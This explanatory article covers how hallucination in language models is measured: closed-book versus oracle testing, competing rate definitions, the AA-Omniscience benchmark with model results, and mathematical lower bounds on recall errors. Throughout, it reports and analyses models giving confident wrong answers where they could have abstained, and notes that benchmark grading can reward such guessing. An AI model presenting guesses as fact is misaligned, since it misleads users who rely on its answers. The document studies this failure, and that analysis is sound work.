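# Measuring hallucination in language models with and without the evidence, and why the rate may not reach zero

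## What counts as a hallucination, and under which conditions

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A hallucination may be a small error, such as a wrong date or figure, or a complete invention, such as a book or court case that doesn't exist.

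Researchers measure hallucination by asking a model questions with known answers and counting the wrong replies. The count depends heavily on what information the model is given. A model answering from memory gets many questions wrong that it gets right when given the relevant page. In many tests, though, some answers are still counted as wrong with the page, and these are harder to explain. The model may have misread the page, miscalculated, or answered a question that the page doesn't contain enough information to answer. The answer may also have been right but marked wrong.

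### Answering from memory and answering from a text

During training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next word well across a huge amount of text. Facts enter the parameters as a by-product. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this process by training small models on invented biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Their performance then stalled while the circuitry for recall formed, and the stall lasted longer when the biographies covered more people. The models learned which birthplace belonged to which person only after the stall.

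Recall resembles a lookup. An early layer combines the parts of a name into a representation of the person, later layers use that representation as a key to stored information, and a final step selects the attribute that the sentence calls for. In these experiments, the models began to hallucinate as soon as they had learned about individuals, making overconfident predictions about people absent from their training data.

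Models hardly ever misspell a word, because spelling follows patterns, but they make up birthdays, which don't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program can work out a pet's birthday from its picture. Similarly, a model that doesn't have a birthday in its parameters can't work it out, but it can still easily predict a plausible date.

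The model could also decline to answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that declining was the default. A circuit that leads to a reply of "insufficient information" stays on unless a signal for familiar names suppresses it. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan triggers that signal, but the unknown name "Michael Batkin" does not. When the researchers activated the signal artificially, the model stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same misfire can occur without intervention when a model recognises a name but has nothing else stored about the person.

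When the model is given a document, the task becomes reading comprehension. The model has to find the relevant passage, combine it with others if the question requires it, and turn the result into an answer. The fact no longer needs to be stored in the model's parameters, but what is stored there still affects the answer, so the model may answer correctly without using the document.

### Closed-book, retrieval and oracle conditions

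In the closed-book condition, the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. In the retrieval condition, it also has documents found by a search system or by its own searches, which may not contain the evidence it needs. In the oracle condition, the researchers give the model the passages or pages that contain the evidence. The name refers to an imaginary search system that always finds the right evidence.

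*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) reports closed-book and oracle tests on the same questions. The benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the college teams that went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6 out of 100 from memory and 84.7 with the Wikipedia page each question was based on. The score falls when a model omits entries as well as when it invents them, so the 15.3 points missing from the oracle score are not a hallucination rate.

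The gain is sometimes smaller. In *MoNaCo* (2025), whose questions can draw on dozens of documents, giving models all the evidence raised scores by only about ten points, to 58.7. Documents from an ordinary keyword search lowered scores below the closed-book level, so scores with retrieval need not fall between the closed-book and full-evidence scores.

### False about the world, or unsupported by the text

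The word "hallucination" first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Researchers studying automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the original document does not support, even a true one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces this history, which left the field with two standards of comparison, the supplied text and facts about the world.

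Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, add a third basis for comparison, the training data. They call a statement an intrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the text supplied to the model. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the supplied text can neither support nor refute it. They distinguish both from factuality, which they define as correctness against established outside sources.

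In one example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place and answers Tokyo. That has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another, a model receives a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document. It answers Paris, which is true but counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. A model that describes the book collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, produces an extrinsic hallucination.

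Other researchers use "extrinsic" differently. In older work on summaries, an extrinsic statement is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts, so it may well be true. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term for statements that are false about the real world. Consistency with training data is also hard to test, since outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it.

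Most closed-book tests compare a model's reply with a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, so they measure falsehood about the world. Tests with documents can also measure grounding, which is how well an answer agrees with the documents it is supposed to be based on. The broad definition of hallucination covers both kinds of failure, so it includes the Tokyo answer.

Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, because they consider a wrong guess with an honest hedge to be a hypothesis for the user to check. A benchmark that sorts replies only into right, wrong and abstained has no separate category for such a guess.

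### Three outcomes and three rates

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Write R for the number of right answers, W for wrong answers and A for abstentions. Three different rates then have W on top:

- wrong-answer share = W / (R + W + A)
- error rate among attempts = W / (R + W)
- failure-to-abstain rate = W / (W + A)

Wrong answers can be counted as a share of three different totals. The first rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The second is the share of its answers that are wrong. The third covers only the questions the model did not get right, and is the share of these that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Bang and colleagues call the second the "hallucination rate", while *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses that name for the third and adds partly correct answers to the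 denominator.

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, it is wrong on 10% of all questions, 14.3% of those it attempted and 25% of those it did not answer correctly. The table adds an invented result for the same model with documents, and two real results that OpenAI published in 2025 for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong-answer share | Error rate among attempts | Failure-to-abstain rate |
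|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, closed-book | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14.3% | 25% |
| Example, with documents | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54.2% | 33.3% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 75.8% | 98.7% |

The two OpenAI models are almost equally accurate, but one gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other. In the invented example, with documents, the model gives 30 more right answers and no more wrong ones, but its failure-to-abstain rate quadruples. That rate helps describe how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but it is a poor guide to whether evidence reduced the number of errors.

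Yona and colleagues point out that any model can bring W to zero by abstaining on everything. Abstaining only on the errors is much harder, because a model's confidence doesn't perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In their simulation with a typical degree of separation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers.

### What a comparison of conditions can show

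If a model gets a question wrong from memory but right with the evidence, the simplest explanation is that it lacked access to the fact. If the error occurs in the retrieval condition but disappears in the oracle condition, the search probably missed the passage or returned it among distracting ones. An error that persists in the oracle condition needs another explanation, such as faulty reading or reasoning, failure to abstain, or a fault in the test.

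The ListQA results fit this reasoning fairly well. Answering from memory, the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 16.0 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 27.0. With the source page, Gemma led with 80.5 to GPT-5.4 mini's 75.8. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that closed-book scores reflect stored knowledge rather than reading ability, and they attribute most of the remaining shortfall to composition, which means selecting and arranging facts already on the page.

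Knowledge that seems to be missing may instead be stored in the model but not recalled. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could complete a fact when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. By this measure, frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the tested facts. Yet they could not recall 25–33% of the facts in response to ordinary questions unless they reasoned at length first. Supplying the page fixes the error whether the fact was never stored or was stored but not recalled, so the improvement alone doesn't show which problem the model had.

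For results that fall between the closed-book and oracle scores, Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes a ratio:

recovered share = (score with retrieval − closed-book score) / (oracle score − closed-book score)

Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with retrieval and 0.90 in the oracle condition, but their closed-book scores are 0.10 and 0.50. Retrieval has recovered 0.50 of a possible 0.80 (62.5%) for the first system and 0.10 of a possible 0.40 (25%) for the second, a difference that the retrieval score alone doesn't show. The ratio is meaningless when the oracle score is no higher than the closed-book score, and Xia discards such cases.

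Comparing hallucination rates requires the same questions and the same grader (the person or program that marks the answers) in every condition. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) keeps the input format and the marking fixed and changes only the information supplied to the model.

The evidence must also be complete, and this is where I would expect the most trouble in practice.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, point out that even "oracle" documents vary in how much of the answer they contain. They had a model judge whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer a question, and it was 93% accurate on 115 hard, human-labelled cases. For Musique, a set of questions that each require several linked facts, it judged the text insufficient in 55.4% of cases. When the text is insufficient, a wrong answer is not evidence that the model being tested misread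 it. Annotators may also leave out a neighbouring sentence that would have helped, which is why Xia calls the oracle condition a reference and "not a guaranteed ceiling".

The last assumption is that a model is similarly willing to abstain with and without documents, but documents tend to reduce that willingness. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and on 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100% to 18.6%. *IRB* (2026) similarly reports that models that rejected a question's false premise from memory appeared more inclined to attempt an answer once they had documents.

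Such a shift can hide the effect of the evidence. In the invented example above, the model gave ten wrong answers in both conditions. With the documents, it may have corrected eight of the original ten but also answered all 30 questions on which it had abstained, getting eight of those wrong. The total would still be ten, but eight of the errors would be new. Only a question-by-question comparison would reveal this.

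Even when the assumptions hold, the remaining errors are of several kinds. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) sorts 2,588 failures of small models in the oracle condition. For the largest model, with seven billion parameters, 61% of the failures were replies with no meaningful overlap with the passage, and 24% were refusals even though the passage contained the answer. Refusals lower accuracy, but they are not hallucinations. Another 7–8% of errors were due to format, such as a correct answer with too many extra words for the scoring rule.

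### Four meanings of "floor"

A floor is a level below which a hallucination rate does not fall. The word can refer to the lowest rate observed so far on a benchmark, though a later model may have a lower one.

Hallucination can also refer to the residual error, meaning the wrong answers that remain in the oracle condition, where the model is given the source page. Supplying more facts will not remove these errors, but a better model might. In this condition, scores on ListQA ranged from 37.6 for Ministral 3 3B to 84.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the residual error depends a great deal on the model.

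A proved lower bound is a stronger result because it holds for every model that meets certain conditions. Kalai and Vempala proved one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts whose truth can't be determined from the training data. Their bound applies to calibrated models, roughly those whose probabilities match actual frequencies. A later paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, derives lower bounds on error that hold even if the training data contain no mistakes. Neither result means that a finished chatbot must hallucinate, and OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain.

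Finally, errors in the test itself can keep the measured rate above zero. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of their automatically generated reference answers and found 2.8% of them wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would still be marked wrong on about 3% of them, even if the grader made no mistakes. For ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran audited 481 questions and found faults in eight (1.7%), mostly because the question was ambiguous. A measured rate of 2% or 3% on tests like these may be indistinguishable from zero.

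## Recall without documents in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience follows the pattern of SimpleQA, the source of the two OpenAI results in the table above. Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 with the paper *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The test has 4,326 short questions, each meant to have a single answer that doesn't change over time, and a grading model marks every reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The questions are deliberately hard. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, at least one AI model failed each of them during screening, so the error rate is higher than it would be on a random sample.

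Some of the reference answers were wrong too. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions had faults. In 2025 Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions drawn from the original. They removed incorrect reference answers and near-duplicates, and cut back the number of questions on overrepresented topics.

### Writing and marking the questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions and people only reviewed and validated them, whereas SimpleQA's questions were written by people.

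The agent starts from an up-to-date, authoritative document, such as the official documentation of a programming language, and turns a fact from it into a question with a short, exact answer. It then filters the questions for similarity, difficulty and ambiguity, and rewrites or discards the ones that fail. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. They also describe a question it discarded, about the date on which the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because answering it requires knowledge of the document rather than the subject. Artificial Analysis also tried every question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. The scores therefore describe performance on questions chosen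 to be hard, as they do for SimpleQA.

The tested model gets no documents or tools. The prompt asks for only the answer and states that admitting a lack of knowledge is better than answering wrongly. A grading model, originally Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labels each reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted.

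Hedged guesses also count as not attempted. In an example from the grader's instructions, a model says it doesn't know who devised a certain philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the reply gets no credit. The rule at least avoids penalizing honest hedges, which Yona and colleagues would not call hallucinations.

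The instructions are less consistent about numbers. An answer of "100.2 million" is correct where the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct where it is 28 million. A height of 1.75 metres is also correct where the reference answer is 1.73. Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because it agreed with human markers better than three alternatives did, and repeated runs gave almost identical scores. However, repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading of several tests, including this one, and reported a slight rise in overall scores.

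### How the index works

Write R, W and A for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, as before, and P for partly correct answers. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

index = 100 × (R − W) / (R + P + W + A)

A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one, and gets zero for an abstention or a partly correct answer. The index runs from −100, for a model that gets every question wrong, to 100, for one that gets every question right. If a model has a probability p of being right, it gains p − (1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only when p is above one half. The prompt doesn't include this threshold, although OpenAI researchers have proposed that tests should state theirs.

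Artificial Analysis also reports accuracy, which is R divided by all questions, and the failure-to-abstain rate, here W / (P + W + A). The three figures are linked. The share of questions a model did not get right is 1 − accuracy, and the failure-to-abstain rate is the part of that share on which it gave a wrong answer. So, with both written as fractions,

index = 100 × [accuracy − failure-to-abstain rate × (1 − accuracy)]

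Readers can use any two of the published figures to calculate the third, as well as the two rates that Artificial Analysis doesn't report (the wrong-answer share and the error rate among attempts). This is useful because news reports often quote one figure on its own.

### Results at launch

Of the 36 models in the November 2025 paper, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. The accuracy and failure-to-abstain rates in the table come from the paper and from the launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues. The wrong-answer shares, the error rates among attempts and the figures marked ≈ are calculated from the formulas.

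| | Accuracy | Failure-to-abstain rate | Wrong-answer share | Error rate among attempts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | ≈ −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | ≈ −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered equally many questions correctly, but GPT-5 scored ten points lower because it gave more wrong answers where it could have abstained. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest failure-to-abstain rate, but the answers it gave were wrong about as often as GPT-5's. It could answer far fewer questions correctly, so it had many more occasions to abstain, and it abstained on most of them. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like this may suit work with search tools, where recognising a gap in its knowledge can prompt a search.

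Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released days later, took first place with an index of 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it answered 53% of the questions correctly and had a failure-to-abstain rate of 88%. It led because of its higher accuracy, though it still guessed on most of the questions it didn't know the answer to.

Accuracy rises with model size, but the failure-to-abstain rate does not follow that pattern. On the March 2026 leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 8.1% of the questions correctly and the 70-billion-parameter version answered 19.4%. At launch, some small models scored better on the index than much larger ones.

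### Fewer wrong answers at the same accuracy

Successive models by the same developer give the best evidence that accuracy and how often a model abstains can change separately. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 55.9% and an index of 16, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 55.3% and 33. The index is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to about 22%, while right answers fell by less than one point. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar change in OpenAI's models, with the failure-to-abstain rate falling from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy.

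This is a better trade-off than the simulation by Yona and colleagues suggests, where a large cut in errors also eliminated half of the valid answers. Perhaps the newer models are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They may also have learned new facts, which made up for right answers they now withhold. The totals fit either explanation, and only a question-by-question comparison of the two models could distinguish them.

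By autumn 2026 many of the questions were easy for the leading models, and Artificial Analysis removed these in a new version, v1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, v1.1 has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once, without tools. Most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original. In early November 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

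Gemini 4 Carbon had a failure-to-abstain rate of 11%. Together with its index, this implies that out of every 100 questions, it got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and left about 36 unanswered or only partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 right and 22 wrong, and left 10 unanswered or only partly answered.

Which of these two models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a hospital and a quiz team might reasonably penalize wrong answers differently. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by eight points. Jackson and colleagues mention that a later version might use a smaller penalty of half a point, which would put the two models about level, at 56 and 57. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would win easily.

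### The 4.2% reported for Gemini 4 Carbon

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower figure for the same model, attributes it to AA-Omniscience v1.1, and describes it as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon. Both rates are percentages of the replies that were not fully correct, whereas a reader would naturally take the claim that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" to mean that it is wrong on 4.2% of all questions.

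The 4.2% most likely belongs to Gemini 4 Argon, whose published figure of 4% is rounded. It could also be an attempt to calculate Gemini 4 Carbon's share of wrong answers, which is about 4.6%, but 4.2% is slightly below the range of about 4.3% to 4.8% that rounding in the published figures allows.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) made a related mistake when it called Gemini 4 Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate because it had the highest index. Gemini 4 Argon has a lower failure-to-abstain rate, at 4%. Its index isn't among the top three, so it can't be above 46, and with that rate the model must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the higher index because it gets roughly ten more questions in every hundred right, though it also gets a few more wrong.

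### A one-billion-parameter model with a rate of 1%

MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, has the lowest failure-to-abstain rate on the original version. It has one billion parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. On the September 2026 leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, its rate was 1%, and the next-lowest model's was 12%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that leaderboard, 67%, and an index of 43. It was therefore wrong on about 24% of the questions, and its failure-to-abstain rate was about 73%.

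Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) explains this result, reporting that the model declined to answer the vast majority of questions and had an index of −1. Together, the index and the 1% hallucination rate imply an accuracy of at most 1%. A rate that rounds to 1% is at most 1.5%, so the model answered at most 1.5% of all questions wrongly. An index that rounds to −1 is at most −0.5, so the share of right answers must be at least half a percentage point lower than the share of wrong ones.

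Out of 6,000 questions, then, the model got no more than about 60 right and somewhere between 30 and 90 wrong, and it gave no full answer to at least 5,850. More than half of the definite answers it gave were wrong. (The index dates from May and the rate from September, so the calculation assumes that neither changed much in between.)

Other models of this size answer about as few questions correctly but rarely decline to answer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 0.8B scored −89 without extended reasoning, so it must have answered at least 88% of all questions incorrectly. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked whether MiniCPM5-1B's result was a mistake, since it appeared to beat the best commercial models. OpenBMB replied that a small model can achieve a low hallucination rate by often refusing to answer, and that the result should not be taken as a sign of outstanding knowledge.

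Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenBMB's larger model, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% correctly, with a failure-to-abstain rate of 22% and an index of −12. It answered at least eight times as many questions correctly as the smaller model, but its failure-to-abstain rate and index were both worse.

### Whether the results show a closed-book floor

A model answering from memory can always abstain instead of hallucinating, and MiniCPM5-1B, which appeared six months after the benchmark's launch, almost always does. So although no capable model has a hallucination rate of zero, these rates don't show that some hallucination is unavoidable. Jackson and colleagues calculated at launch that a model that declined every question would have an index of 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36. They noted, however, that no model they tested declined more than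 58% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and abstention separately in its general ranking of models. Accuracy on this test has a weight of 10%, and one minus the failure-to-abstain rate has a weight of 5%. A model that always abstains would get the full 5% and none of the 10%.

The rate is also hard to compare between models because its denominator leaves out the questions a model got right, so each model's rate covers a different set of questions. It covers the hardest third of v1.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 and nearly all of the original version for MiniCPM5-1B.

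In March 2026 the leaderboard listed a hallucination rate of 0% for both Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.1 Opus, though Claude 4.1 Opus had scored 48% at launch. The zeros probably reflect missing data, since neither model appears in the accuracy figures on the same page.

A better way to look for a floor is to measure how few wrong answers a model can give while still getting a certain number right. At launch in 2025, the model with the highest index got 36% of the questions right and 31% wrong. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, on a version without the easiest questions. These results don't suggest a level below which the share of wrong answers can't fall. The mathematical proofs that recall errors are to be expected still allow models to avoid those errors by abstaining.

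### What the test leaves open without an oracle condition

AA-Omniscience tests models only in the closed-book condition, so it can't separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it failed to recall. Its results still contain some evidence of failed recall. In March 2026, GPT-5 answered 28.1% of the questions correctly at its minimal reasoning setting and 40.7% at its high setting. Extra reasoning can't add facts to a model's parameters. Some of the gain may come from deduction or better guessing, but the rest must come from facts that the model had stored but failed to recall at the minimal setting. Calderon and colleagues also found this kind of recall failure, using a different method.

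In either case the model could have abstained, so every confident wrong answer is also a failure to abstain. Some answers marked wrong may be right, though. GPT-5 produced the reference answers, and Jackson and colleagues report no error rate for them. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. If the same share of these reference answers were wrong, the errors would hardly matter for a model with a wrong-answer share of 22%, but they could explain much of a share of 2% or 3%.

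An oracle condition, in which the model is given the source document for each question, would help with all of this. It looks feasible because the agent wrote each question from such a document. Someone could then check any remaining errors against the document to see whether the model or the reference answer was wrong.

Testing SimpleQA's questions with documents can reveal errors that missing documents don't explain. For the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi ran the benchmark's 4,326 questions through Google Search and checked the AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini models write from search results. The Decoder reports that 85% were correct with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA itself contains incorrect information, and Oumi checked the answers with an AI model that makes mistakes of its own, so the remaining 9% isn't a reliable error rate.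 Some of the errors are real, though. Google's system found the website that lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, then answered that there was no record of his induction. Asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism page but named the wrong river.

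## A mathematical lower bound on recall errors

Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on hallucination in 2024 for a simplified setting in which the model isn't asked questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, revises the 2025 preprint *Why language models hallucinate*.

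The proof applies to base models, which have learned to predict text in pretraining but have not gone through post-training. In post-training, developers turn the model into a chatbot and try to reduce its errors. Kalai and colleagues give a separate argument, based on how benchmarks grade answers, for why hallucinations persist after post-training.

### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. After the word "tuna", a phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" or "salad". A program that writes whole sentences in the same way will describe lunches that never happened, because it can't infer what Wilkins ate from other people's lunches. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from a rule that a model can learn, and they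 find no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong.

In the later version, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed list and independently of every other question. For a birthday in a fixed format, the list has 365 dates, 364 of them wrong. The training data are all true and may include "I don't know" replies, which count as valid.

Some models never make an error under these conditions, such as one that always replies "I don't know" or one that only repeats sentences from its training data. Any proof that base models make errors must therefore exclude such models, and here the calibration condition excludes them.

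### From writing answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with judging whether a finished statement is valid. In their imagined test, half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. If there are E plausible false texts, the model's verdict is "valid" for every text with a probability above 1/E and "invalid" for the rest. Write V for the number of valid texts, m for the share of the test that the model misjudges, and δ for its miscalibration. Then

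error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

The factor of two comes from how much a wrongly accepted false text adds to m and to the error rate. Each false text makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so wrongly accepting one adds 1/(2E) to m. The model must also generate that text with a probability above 1/E, which adds at least twice as much to the error rate.

The model may also wrongly reject valid texts by giving them probabilities below the cutoff. Their total probability is at most V/E. But a calibrated model puts as much probability below the cutoff as the training source does, and any of it not on valid texts must be on false ones.

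Suppose a model has to give a person's birthday, has no information about it, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as wrong, including the right one. It misclassifies all the true examples and none of the false ones, so m is one half. If the right date is the only valid reply, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

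### What calibration means in the proof

δ is the difference between how often the model writes a text to which it gives a probability above the cutoff and how often such a text occurs in the source of the training data. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster whose average predicted chance of rain matches the share of rainy days. A forecaster can meet this weak requirement without being much use on any particular day.

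Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ isn't zero, the model could predict its training data better by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the texts above the cutoff by a common factor. Training adjusts the model to improve these predictions, so a model flexible enough to make this change should end up close to calibrated.

A model that always replies "I don't know" is badly calibrated if the training data always state the date. It puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the data, so δ is 1 and the minimum error rate disappears.

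In the proof, calibration means matching the training data, which is different from a model's ability to judge its own chances of being right. A chatbot that answers "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training data is miscalibrated by this definition, even if it abstains on exactly the right questions.

### Facts seen only once

For arbitrary facts, m depends on how many questions the training data leave unanswered. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). If the training data never answer a question, the finished model can't depend on the correct answer, so we can treat that answer as if it were chosen at random after training. The model's judgments on such questions are then no better than chance and are wrong half the time on average. Doubling that half gives an error rate close to 100%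 on these questions. The overall error rate is therefore at least roughly the share of questions that the training data never answered.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the share of facts missing from a dataset, which can't be counted directly. If one example is removed, the remaining data lack its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once. The share of examples with such facts, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates the chance that the next fact from the same source will be new. In a hypothetical case where 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

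The proof uses the facts a model has seen only once to estimate how many others it has never seen. It doesn't require the model to get the facts seen once wrong. The supplement describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and invents answers only to questions it has never seen answered.

Write s for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and E for the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

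error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The second term has a 2 because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for the chance that the singleton rate is a poor estimate in a small dataset. The table shows how large an effect the third term has for birthdays with a singleton rate of 25% and perfect calibration.

| | 10,000 training examples | 100 million training examples |
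|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 25% | 25% |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Subtract (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 90.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Subtract δ | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum error rate | none (the result is negative) | 23.0% |

With 10,000 examples, the theorem gives no minimum. The bound becomes positive at about 200,000 examples and approaches the singleton rate minus half a percentage point as the data grow. For large datasets, the bound is nearly the best possible. When every question has the same number of wrong answers, the memorising model in the supplement has an error rate of at most s − s/(E + 1) + 13/√N. This limit is 25.1% for 100 million examples, so no proof could raise the minimum much above 23% in this case.

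Kalai and Vempala's original bound is much weaker for birthdays. It subtracts from the singleton rate 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones, along with terms for miscalibration and dataset size. With 364 false dates for every true one, the ratio term is already 82 percentage points, more than most plausible singleton rates. The bound is better suited to facts like Wilkins's lunch, where the false combinations of person, food, place and reason far outnumber the true ones.

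### Errors that the singleton rate does not explain

The singleton rate for national capitals is close to zero because training data mention each capital many times. The theorem therefore gives no minimum error rate for capitals, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship among hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

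Fabricated references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but they are harder to explain with the theorem. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles should appear several times in a large dataset, and the theorem would predict few errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause, since a model's parameters have to store much more than titles. If that's right, a better model, or one that consults a database of titles, could avoid these errors without any new information.

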